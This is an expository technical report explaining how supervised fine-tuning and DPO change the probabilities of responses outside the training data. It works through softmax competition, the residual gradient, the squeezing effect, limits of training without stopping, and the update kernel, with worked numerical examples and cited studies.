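# How supervised fine-tuning changes the probabilities of responses not in the training data

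## Background: fine-tuning and the probability of a response

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of prompts and responses to make it more likely to give each response to its prompt. Developers use it mostly to turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while the fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

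No training set contains every question, so supervised fine-tuning is useful only because it also affects responses to questions outside that set. Some of these effects are unwanted. A fine-tuned model may answer one question with a phrase from the training answer to a different question, and training on a narrow topic can change behaviour on unrelated prompts.

In this report, the *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion. A *target response* is the response that the training data pair with a prompt. An *untrained response* to a prompt is any response that is not a target for that prompt, even if it is a target for another prompt.

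### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every string of tokens, even nonsense, has some probability that fine-tuning can raise or lower.

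All this concerns one token. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out, the probability of a whole response needs a definition of its own, and the chain rule of probability supplies it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

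where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris" (probability 0.6), then a full stop (0.5), then the marker that ends its turn (0.9). The response has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Its log-probability, in natural logarithms, is −0.51 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.31.

The probability of a response includes the probability of its end marker, which is easy to forget. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computes how probable each integer is when a prompt asks a model for a random number. The calculation has to include the probability of stopping after the integer, because the text "1" is also the beginning of the text "17". When the end marker counts as part of the response, no response is the beginning of another, and the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, provided that the model always stops eventually.

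Long responses have tiny probabilities, even when the model predicts each token well. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each token in a 100-token response, the response has a log-probability of about −69, or a probability near 10⁻³⁰.

### The loss, and training on given prefixes

For one training example the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the target response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

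Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of this quantity over the data. Lambert notes that pretraining uses the same loss. SFT uses different data, and developers mask the prompt tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. SFT also takes smaller steps. The open model OLMo 2, for example, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

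The formula has no term for any response other than the target, so fine-tuning changes the probabilities of other responses only through the softmax and the parameters that all responses share.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) writes the same loss as a comparison, at each position, between the model's probabilities and a "one-hot" target, which puts probability 1 on the token in the data and 0 on every other token. The difference between the two sets the direction of the training step. The paper stresses that the token in the data is rarely the only good one, because the same prompt usually allows other phrasings and other routes to the answer. Fully matching the one-hot target would reduce the probability of all these alternatives to zero.

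During training, the model predicts each target token from the true preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. When the model later writes a response, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how it can turn an early mistake into a cascade of errors. In a simple version that Bachmann and Nagarajan give, a model that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token reproduces a response of $L$ tokens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one wrong token within 200 is above 0.86.

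They also raise a more fundamental concern, that teacher forcing can fail to teach a model the hardest step of a task. They trained models to find a path in a star-shaped graph from the centre to a named end point on one of the arms. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true path so far, so every step after the first is trivial because only one edge leads onward. This left too little signal for the models to learn the first step, choosing the arm, and both architectures they tried, the Transformer and Mamba, failed. On a star with five arms of five steps each, a model that can only follow edges would have to guess the first step but would get the other four right when given the true prefix. Its token accuracy would average 84%, but it would find the whole path only one time in five.

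### Kinds of untrained response

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so researchers track only a few. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) made the most systematic selection, choosing fourteen types of response for each of 500 training prompts. The five types below are based on theirs, with some merged. In the example, the user asks how to get cigarette odour out of a room, and the target response asks the user what happened.

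| Kind of untrained response | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the target | A request, in other words, for details about the smell |
| Worse answer to the same prompt | A vague offer of help if the user describes the situation |
| Target of another prompt | A remark about next month's game releases |
| Nonsense text | The words of the target in random order |
| Response to a prompt outside the data | Any answer to a question from the test set |

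The boundaries between these kinds of response are not sharp. Ren and Sutherland had ChatGPT produce one set of rewordings that keep the target's meaning but change its form, and another that keep its form but change its meaning, because a network may treat either as similar to the target. They also tracked fluent but irrelevant sentences, such as one about a dancing purple cat, which fall between an answer to another prompt and nonsense. The game-release remark is a special case because the model does train on that text, but as the response to a different prompt.

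The worse answers usually come from preference data. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected* by human raters or another model. SFT on such data uses only the chosen answer. Preference-tuning methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) use both, and train the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The rejected answer is convenient for studying SFT because it is a plausible reply to the same prompt the model trains on.

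In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen answers from preference pairs. This did not significantly raise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They do not find this surprising, since SFT includes no signal that the rejected answer is worse. The models were of the GPT-2 to Llama 2 generation, but the reasoning does not depend on their size. Length also complicates such comparisons, because chosen answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the log-probability. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by length, though Chen and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone would sample from the resulting scores.

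### Two ways to measure a shift

A researcher can measure how fine-tuning changed the probability of a response by *scoring* it, which means feeding the fixed text to the model before and after training and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens each time. This works even for texts too rare to appear in a sample. The researcher can also sample from both models and *count* how often the response, or some class of responses, appears. The samples may include outputs that the researcher didn't think to score.

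In principle, a model that samples from its unmodified probabilities writes a given response as often as the response's computed probability implies. Ansari checked this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by asking it to name a number from 1 to 30. The computed probability of its most likely answer, among valid answers, was 0.579, and the estimate from 5,000 sampled generations was 0.587.

A response's computed probability often differs from how often it appears in samples, mostly for mundane reasons. A tokenizer can have separate tokens for "17" with and without a leading space, so scoring one token misses the probability of the other. Sampling software also tends to change the distribution before drawing from it. *Temperature* divides the logits by a constant, and a value below 1 sharpens the distribution. *Top-p truncation* keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of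 probability, such as 95%. For the Qwen model at temperature 0.7, truncation raised the probability of the most likely number from 0.579 to 0.799 and cut the numbers that could appear from 30 to 5. On a second machine with a different number format, 11 numbers could still appear. This was Ansari's extreme case, and across models at temperature 1 the effect of truncation was small. Still, a response not in the training data can become a billion times more likely and never appear in truncated samples. Another can suddenly start appearing because a slight rise in probability moved one of its tokens over the cutoff.

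Opening tokens cause a bigger problem. In its default format, the same Qwen model has a 0.99965 probability of beginning its response with a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. The thirty bare numbers have a combined probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ when scored immediately after the prompt, although the model may well name one of them after it finishes reasoning. *My Answer is C* (2024) documents a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where evaluators commonly use the probability of the first token. For instruction-tuned models, this method heavily misrepresented the answers they wrote out, and refusals increased the mismatch.

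The choice of text to score also matters. Chen and colleagues followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO and compared ranking accuracy, which is measured by scoring fixed pairs of answers, with win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own writing to a baseline. Both rose at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) suggests that the two need not move together because the model might hardly ever write the answers in a fixed set of pairs.

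Scoring responses by their log-probabilities can reveal what a model has learned even when its written answers do not. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports that log-probabilities consistently separated plausible events from implausible ones in both base and instruction-tuned models, while most direct questions to the same models got answers at or below chance. But showing that fine-tuning made a behaviour more common requires sampling responses.

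Researchers also want a single number for how far a whole distribution has moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the average is taken over $P$. Suppose a base model splits evenly between two answers, and fine-tuning shifts the split to 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.64. In the other direction it is 1.61, because the base model gives the second answer half the time and the tuned model rarely does. To estimate the divergence of a real tuned model from its base model, one samples responses from the tuned model and computes their probabilities under both models.

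The average SFT loss over the data equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$ plus the entropy of the data. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence.

### How many responses can rise together

Because probabilities sum to one, any gain for the target must be matched by an equal total loss among other responses, but for whole responses this loss is too small to explain much about how their probabilities change. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, SFT raised the average log-probability of a target from about −130 to about −90, an increase in probability by a factor of $e^{40}$, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The resulting probability is still only $e^{-90}$, or about 10⁻³⁹, so it would take roughly 10³⁹ samples to see the target once, word for word.

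If all fourteen tracked responses to a prompt rose to that level, their combined probability would be about 10⁻³⁸. The total probability of all other responses would fall by the same amount, which is too small to measure. These figures come from averages of logarithms over many prompts, and some individual responses, especially short ones, are far more likely. Every curve on a chart can therefore rise even though the probabilities of all possible whole responses must sum to one, and that fixed sum is not an adequate explanation for a curve that falls.

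When answers are short, a high probability for one can leave little for the others, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. When Ansari had the instruction-tuned version of Google's gemma-3-4b begin its reply with "Answer:", the model gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996, which left at most 0.0004 for the other twenty-nine numbers combined. The same limit applies at each token of a long response, where one candidate may have a probability of 90%, leaving 10% for the rest of the vocabulary.

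### Four accounts of the side effects

The *competition* account starts from a single token position, where softmax probabilities sum to one, so a step that raises the target token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens. On the *shared-parameter* account, the same weights compute the logits for every prompt and response, so a step on one example also changes the logits for examples that the network processes similarly. On the *inference* account, the training examples are evidence about who is speaking or what the task is, and the model shifts towards everything else that such a speaker would write. On the *distance* account, the size of the side effects depends on how far the target responses are from what the model would have written without the training.

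These accounts are partly compatible. Competition and shared parameters are two factors in one equation for the effect of a training step, so the only possible dispute is over which factor dominates, and when. Inference about a speaker, if it happens, must also happen through the shared parameters, but that account adds a claim about the pattern the changes follow. Distance has more to do with how large the changes are than with what changes.

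These accounts explain particular cases differently. If a model trains on one answer to a prompt, competition alone predicts that a paraphrase of that answer will lose probability, but shared parameters can make it gain. When a newly taught fact appears in answers to other questions, the cause may be surface similarity between the prompts or a change in what the model infers about the task. Competition alone has trouble explaining why narrow training changes behavior on unrelated prompts, because the softmax at one prompt doesn't directly affect the softmax at another. The inference account predicts a coherent change of character. If fine-tuned models give less varied answers, the cause may be the one-hot target, or training data that was narrow and unlike the model's own output.

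## Competition for a fixed total of probability

The competition account attributes side effects to the fixed total of probability at each token position. One strength of the account is that this constraint holds for every language model with a softmax output, whatever its architecture. Another is that the account requires no theory of which responses resemble each other.

Competition for a fixed total of probability also fits the SFT loss, which includes only the target token's probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as if it came from reinforcement learning, where a model samples tokens and receives rewards for them. The reward for the target token scales with one over its probability, and the reward for every other token is zero. Since nothing directly penalises the other tokens, the paper attributes their decline to the softmax constraint that all probabilities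 sum to one.

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends his work with Sutherland, Ren (2025) argues that the fixed total puts downward pressure on the probability of every response except the target. As evidence, he points to sequences of random words, whose log-probabilities fell throughout fine-tuning. These sequences are too unlike the target for training on it to raise their probabilities.

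Raising one token's probability at a single position always lowers the combined probability of the other tokens, but the probability of any particular one may not fall. A short calculus derivation shows when this happens.

### The residual

A model that is only a lookup table stores one adjustable logit per vocabulary token for each context (a prompt plus the tokens so far), and changing one logit does not change the others. This model isolates the effect of competition because the softmax is the only connection between its outputs.

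With target token $y$, the loss at one position is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The first term has slope −1 with respect to $z_y$ and 0 with respect to every other logit. The second term has slope $e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$ with respect to $z_i$, which is just $p_i$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves each logit against the slope of the loss, so

$$\Delta z_y = \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

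Written as a vector, the change is $\eta$ times the *residual*, which is the one-hot target minus the predicted probabilities. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the same kind of result in more steps, using the derivative of each probability with respect to each logit.

SFT pushes up the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, so the least likely targets get the hardest pushes. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes both SFT's effectiveness and its fragility to this. Equally unlikely targets get the same push whether they contain something the model needs to learn, are errors, or are just alternatives to a good wording the model was already confident in.

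The components of the residual add up to zero, so the other logits together fall by as much as the target's logit rises. The logit of the most likely wrong output falls the most.

This differs from what "competition for a fixed total" might suggest. Suppose a step raised only the target's logit, by $\delta$. The other exponentials would stay the same while their sum grew, and every other output would shrink by one common factor:

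$$p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1 + p_y\,(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

If an SFT step raised only the target's logit, every other output would lose the same percentage of its probability. A real step also lowers the other logits by unequal amounts, and this changes which outputs lose probability.

### Which other outputs fall

The log-probability of an output is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. For a small step, that logarithm changes by the average logit change, weighted by probability:

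$$\sum_k p_k\, \Delta z_k = \eta \left( p_y - \sum_k p_k^2 \right)$$

Subtracting this from $\Delta z_j = -\eta p_j$ gives the change for any non-target output $j$:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta \left( \sum_k p_k^2 - p_y - p_j \right)$$

The sum of squared probabilities, $\sum_k p_k^2$, is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same. It is close to 1 when one output has nearly all the probability and close to 0 when the probability is spread thinly over many outputs. A non-target output gains probability if its own probability is below $\sum_k p_k^2 - p_y$.

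If the target is already the most likely output, the probabilities of all other outputs fall, because the sum of the squared probabilities never exceeds the largest probability. But if the model gave a wrong output high probability, the threshold is positive, and the unlikely outputs below it become more likely.

In this example, four outputs have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the third is the target. With a step size of 1, the logit changes equal the residual, (−0.50, −0.30, +0.85, −0.05). Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.303, 0.222, 0.351 and 0.048, which sum to 0.924, and dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities. The last column below shows what would have happened if the target had reached the same probability with only its own logit changing.

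| Output | Before | After an SFT step | Only the target's logit raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.328 | 0.365 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.241 | 0.219 |
| Third (target) | 0.150 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Fourth | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.036 |

The fourth output's probability rose slightly, although the model never trained on it and its logit fell. The two likely wrong outputs lost a total of 0.231, slightly more than the target gained, and the difference went to the fourth output.

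The formula predicts the direction correctly. The squares sum to 0.365, so the threshold is 0.365 − 0.15 = 0.215, and only the fourth output lies below it. The predicted size is too large because a step size of 1 is far too large for a first-order formula to be accurate. At a step size of 0.1, the predicted rise is about 1.7% and the true one about 1.6%. The formula always overestimates every output's new probability, because the logarithm of the sum curves upward. At a step size of 1.2, the fourth output's probability would end just below where it started.

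For the odds between two non-target outputs there is an exact rule at any step size:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\; e^{-\eta\,(p_i - p_j)}$$

The probability of the more likely output always falls relative to the other's. In the example, the first output begins 1.67 times as likely as the second and ends 1.36 times as likely. So an SFT step makes the probabilities of the outputs it doesn't train on more even, while concentrating probability on the target.

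*SRFT* (2025), which combines SFT with reinforcement learning, describes the SFT gradient as lowering the probabilities of all other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. This is correct for the logits, but it is wrong for probabilities when the model has most to learn. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a wrong token and 0.01 to the target. Non-target tokens with probabilities below about 0.8 then become more likely, and each very unlikely token gains about $0.8\eta$ in log-probability. A good alternative and a nonsensical token gain by the same factor if they were equally unlikely before the update.

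When a model starts out confidently wrong, a small step towards one output can't push down all the others. Ren and Sutherland did find this pattern in simulations of a softmax classifier with 50 outputs and random weights, and they describe it as consistent across settings. However, large steps can produce it even from a confidently wrong start. Their nominal step size of 0.5 is multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector, so the effective step can be larger than 0.5.

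The gains are also temporary. After enough steps the target becomes the most likely token at its position, and from then on every other token loses probability. Competition can therefore make a token's probability rise and then fall. The log-probability curves of some untrained answers have the same shape, though other causes also contribute to it.

### The same step in reverse

Some training methods lower the probability of specific outputs, including methods for making a model forget a text and many that learn from human preferences. The simplest way to do this is to flip the sign of the SFT step. The penalised output's logit then falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, and every other output's logit rises by $\eta$ times that output's probability.

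In the four-output example, penalising the third output changes the probabilities to about 0.612, 0.301, 0.048 and 0.039. The third output loses 0.102, as intended. The first output, already the most likely, gains 0.112, which is more than the third loses. The second barely changes, and the fourth loses over a fifth of its probability although it was not penalised.

Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove two parts of it for a softmax classifier with fixed features: the probability of the penalised output falls, and the probability of the most likely remaining output rises. Both follow from the logit changes, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The penalised output's probability falls because its logit is the only one that decreases. The most likely remaining output's probability rises because its logit increases the most.

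The rest of their description consists of trends. Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. The squeeze is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, and stronger again when the penalised output was improbable to begin with. The first-order formula with its sign flipped accounts for all of these:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta \left( p_j + p_y - \sum_k p_k^2 \right)$$

An output now needs a probability *above* $\sum_k p_k^2 - p_y$ to gain. A peaked distribution raises this threshold, and so does a small $p_y$. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Penalising the last output sets the threshold at about 0.80, so only the first output gains. Penalising the first makes the threshold negative, so a small step raises the other three.

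Ren and Sutherland saw the same contrast in their 50-output classifier, after giving it high confidence in outputs 5 to 11. When they penalised output 11, the most likely, the lost probability went mainly to outputs 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely outputs hardly changed. When they penalised output 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the probability of output 11 rose sharply and that of every other output fell. The effect was stronger with 1,000 outputs.

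*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the squeezing effect in a minimal classifier with no language or sequences, and concludes that it arises directly from softmax normalisation under negative gradients. This is right if "normalisation" includes the way gradients pass through the softmax, because the fixed sum alone would not cause squeezing. If a step lowered only the penalised output's logit until its probability reached the same 0.048, all the other outputs, including the fourth, would grow by the same factor, to 0.560, 0.336 and 0.056.

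The rise in the other logits concentrates the probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the rule for a loss that penalises the *probability* of a wrong token, in which each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the alternative's probability multiplied by the wrong token's probability. The push therefore weakens as the wrong token becomes rare. Penalising the *log-probability*, as the reversed SFT step does, removes the wrong token's probability from the product, so the push on the penalised logit is almost at full strength even when the token's probability is only 10⁻⁵.

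### Direct preference optimization and the missing probability

Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines an upward push on the chosen response $y^+$ to a prompt $x$ with a downward push on the rejected response $y^-$. It compares the model $\pi$ with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

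where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Ren and Sutherland show that the resulting step is an SFT step on the chosen response plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected one. Both carry the weight $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the loss, so the pushes weaken as the model learns to separate the pair.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it decreases if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20 while the rejected one's falls by 70. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a modified version of DPO, reviews several earlier reports of DPO lowering the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses.

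Ren and Sutherland found the same thing, and also found that the probabilities of all the responses they tracked declined as DPO went on, including rewordings of the chosen response and unrelated sentences. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, some output they did not track must have become more likely.

To find the missing probability, they fed the model the beginning of the chosen response at each position and recorded the log-probability of the single most likely next token. Summed over positions, this rose by 50, from −113 to −63, within 8 epochs (passes through the data). The log-probability of the target responses rose by 40 during SFT. The missing probability had gone to the tokens that were already the most likely.

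Each of these tokens follows the actual text of the chosen response rather than the previously picked token, so together they do not make up a response that the model would write. The most likely token at a position can also change during training. The sum measures how peaked the next-token distributions have become. A peaked distribution does not necessarily produce good text, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this peakedness explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference tuning.

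A rise in this measure also doesn't prove that the downward push caused it. Two further experiments provide evidence about the cause. In one, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for 0, 1 or 10 epochs before DPO. Longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected response less likely, which should make squeezing worse. The probabilities of the tracked responses did fall faster after longer SFT.

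In the other experiment, they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on both the preferred and the rejected response during SFT, so that the rejected one would no longer be improbable when DPO began. Other responses then fell more slowly under DPO, and the log-probability of the most likely tokens dropped at first. Before DPO, this model had a win rate of 0.47 against one prepared in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO on each, its win rate was 0.69 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge and 0.60 with Claude 3 Haiku. This is better evidence than the curves because they changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect. However, the extra SFT data may also have helped in other ways, and the models in these experiments had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

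Squeezing does not occur, however, at a position where the chosen and rejected responses share the same context. There, the upward step adds $\eta(e_{y^+} - p)$ to the logits and the downward step adds $\eta(p - e_{y^-})$, where $e$ denotes a one-hot vector. The $p$ terms cancel, so only the logits of $y^+$ and $y^-$ change, and the probabilities of all other outputs change by one common factor. Ren acknowledges this in his thesis, but answers that two responses share a context only until they diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the steps cancel completely only at the first token. Later in the responses, each step acts in its own context, and the squeezing can build up.

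He tested this on a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16. The training sequences were drawn uniformly at random, so there was no pattern to learn. Upward steps alone made the predictions flatter, but combining them with equally strong downward steps on separate random sequences made the predictions more peaked. The upward and downward steps therefore did not cancel over whole sequences, although they can at a single position.

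In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reinforcement learning for mathematics, where training pushes down the probability of wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and measured how often at least one of 128 sampled answers to a competition problem was correct. Longer training did not steadily improve this figure with any of the three question sets, and they attribute the lack of variety in the model's answers to squeezing. The result is consistent with squeezing but doesn't rule out other reasons why a model's answers might become more alike.

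SFT does not directly push down particular responses, as DPO does with rejected ones. An SFT step lowers the probability of the likeliest wrong output the most. A step that pushes a response down instead raises the probability of the likeliest remaining output the most, which is the squeezing effect. Evidence of squeezing under DPO therefore doesn't show that SFT causes it.

### From single tokens to whole answers

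The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the text before it, so competition between tokens at one position affects every response that shares the text before that position. Suppose the target answer to a request begins with "Sure", and training raises the probability of that first token from 0.1 to 0.5. Every other answer that begins with "Sure" becomes five times as likely if its later token probabilities stay the same. This includes answers whose meaning is quite different from the target's, such as "Sure, but I would advise against it."

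The other answers now have a total probability of 0.5, down from 0.9. If the probability of an answer's first token falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the conditional probabilities of its later tokens stay the same, the whole answer becomes half as likely, regardless of its quality.

An untrained answer competes with the target for probability at the first token where the two differ. Suppose training makes "Sure" five times as likely as the first token. The target continues with "here", and training lowers the probability of "but" at that position from 0.30 to 0.15. Answers that begin "Sure but" are then 2.5 times as likely overall as before (5 × 0.5).

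In the lookup-table model this gives a complete rule. Let $r$ be an untrained response that first differs from the target at position $b$. Then

$$\frac{\pi'(r \mid x)}{\pi(r \mid x)} = \left[ \prod_{t<b} \frac{p'(y_t)}{p(y_t)} \right] \times \frac{p'(r_b)}{p(r_b)}$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the prime marks its value after training. Tokens after position $b$ drop out, because they follow a prefix that never appears in the training data.

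Fine-tuning can make a paraphrase of the target more likely if it starts with the same words as the target, even though competition alone would be expected to make it less likely. A worse answer with the same opening can also gain. The gain depends on how likely the base model was to produce that opening. A first token with a probability of 0.1 can become at most ten times as likely, while one that started at 0.9 can barely rise. A longer shared opening can produce a much larger gain. If five shared tokens each go from 0.3 to 0.9, a response that starts with them becomes 243 times as likely, provided the probabilities of its later tokens stay the same.

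The rule also weakens the evidence from random word sequences. In the lookup table, a nonsense response of 100 words can lose probability only at the first token that differs from the target. Every later token follows a prefix that the model has not trained on, so its probability doesn't change. If those later tokens became less likely in Ren and Sutherland's models, then training must have changed the logits in contexts outside the data. The softmax can't spread a change from one context to another, because it converts each context's logits into probabilities separately.

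### What happens if training never stops

As the target's probability approaches 1, the residual shrinks and each step changes the probabilities less. With only two possible outputs, the probability of the untrained one after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ is roughly $1/(2\eta t)$. It keeps falling, but each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps in total.

Real data can contain several continuations of the same context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analyzes the result of training in that case, using a model that keeps a fixed vector for each context and trains only the final layer, which turns the vector into logits. In his example, "doctor" or "lawyer" might follow "She is excellent at her role as a" in the data, but "run" would not.

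He proves that, under conditions that let the model fit the data as closely as possible, gradient descent brings the differences between the logits of tokens that follow a context in the data toward the logarithms of their frequency ratios. If "doctor" follows three times and "lawyer" once, the difference approaches log 3, or about 1.10, and the probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25. He also proves that the logits of tokens that never follow the context fall further and further behind, while the weights grow without limit. The probabilities of these tokens approach zero but never reach it.

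Most SFT data has only one response per prompt, so almost every context has exactly one observed next token. A model that fit this data perfectly would put all its probability on that token and leave none for good alternatives. If the data had several different responses to the same prompt, a perfect fit would instead give each one a probability that matches its frequency among them.

Ordinary fine-tuning stops long before this limit, after a few passes over the data with small steps. Thrampoulidis's result also assumes that the final layer alone can fit the data. He shows that it can if the context vectors are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, though fewer dimensions may be enough. A set of 5,000 responses with 100 tokens each has up to 500,000 contexts, while the vectors in a language model typically have a few thousand dimensions, so this condition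 doesn't show that the final layer can fit fine-tuning data. A full network may still come close to fitting the data because it can adjust its context vectors as well as its last layer, but the theorem doesn't describe how training would get there. It describes the direction in which the loss pushes the model if training continues. Some researchers change the loss to weaken that push.

### Effects at other prompts

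In the lookup table, a training step changes only the logits for the contexts in one example. Training on a question about cigarette odour in a room would not change the answer to the same question about a car, or even to a slightly reworded version of the original question.

A model like this would only memorise its training set during SFT. Real models also answer new questions differently after fine-tuning, which competition can't explain. The explanation must involve the weights that all contexts share. The residual gives the direction in which training pushes the logits at the trained context, and the update kernel determines how much of that push reaches the logits in other contexts.

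## Shared parameters and similar responses

Ren and Sutherland give an equation for how far and in which direction a training step moves a model's predictions in other contexts. It relates the context that the model trains on, labelled $u$ for "updating", to one that a researcher monitors, labelled $o$ for "observed".

### One step in three factors

Let $J_u$ be the table of slopes of every logit at context $u$ with respect to every weight, and $J_o$ the same table for context $o$. Let $r_u$ be the residual at $u$. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

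$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J_u^\top r_u$$

For a small step, the logits at the observed context then change by the slopes there times the change in the weights:

$$\Delta z(o) \approx J_o\, \Delta\theta = \eta\, J_o J_u^\top r_u = \eta\, K(o,u)\, r_u, \qquad K(o,u) = J_o J_u^\top$$

Finally, a change in logits becomes a change in log-probabilities once the probability-weighted average change is subtracted from each logit. Multiplying by the matrix $A(o) = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(o)^\top$ does this, where $p(o)$ holds the predicted probabilities at $o$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The result is

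$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx \eta\; A(o)\; K(o,u)\; r_u$$

with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. In his thesis, Ren calls $A$ normalization, $K$ similarity and the loss gradient at $u$ (the residual with its sign flipped) the prediction gap. He compares the prediction gap to a force that the other two factors shape before it reaches the observed prediction.

The matrix $A(o)$, the Jacobian of the log-softmax, depends only on the model's current predictions at the observed context. It accounts for competition among tokens at that context. If a token has a probability of 0.9, a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by only a tenth as much, because the softmax's normalizing sum also increases.

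$K(o,u)$ is the update kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much logit $i$ moves at the observed context $o$ for a unit push on logit $j$ at the trained context $u$. The lookup table is the special case in which $K$ is the identity matrix when $o$ and $u$ are the same context and zero when they differ. In a real network, $K$ is rarely exactly zero for different contexts.

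The residual is the only factor that depends on the target. It shrinks as the model learns the target, so further updates on that example change the probabilities of other responses less.

### Fours and nines

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the equation with LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s, and also for images of 9s that look like that image. Predictions for images that look quite different barely change.

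Conversely, training steps on 9s raise the probability of the label "9" on images of 4s. Over a whole training run, the classifier therefore gives "9" a higher probability on images of 4s than most other wrong labels. The same happens between 5 and 3 and between 8 and 5.

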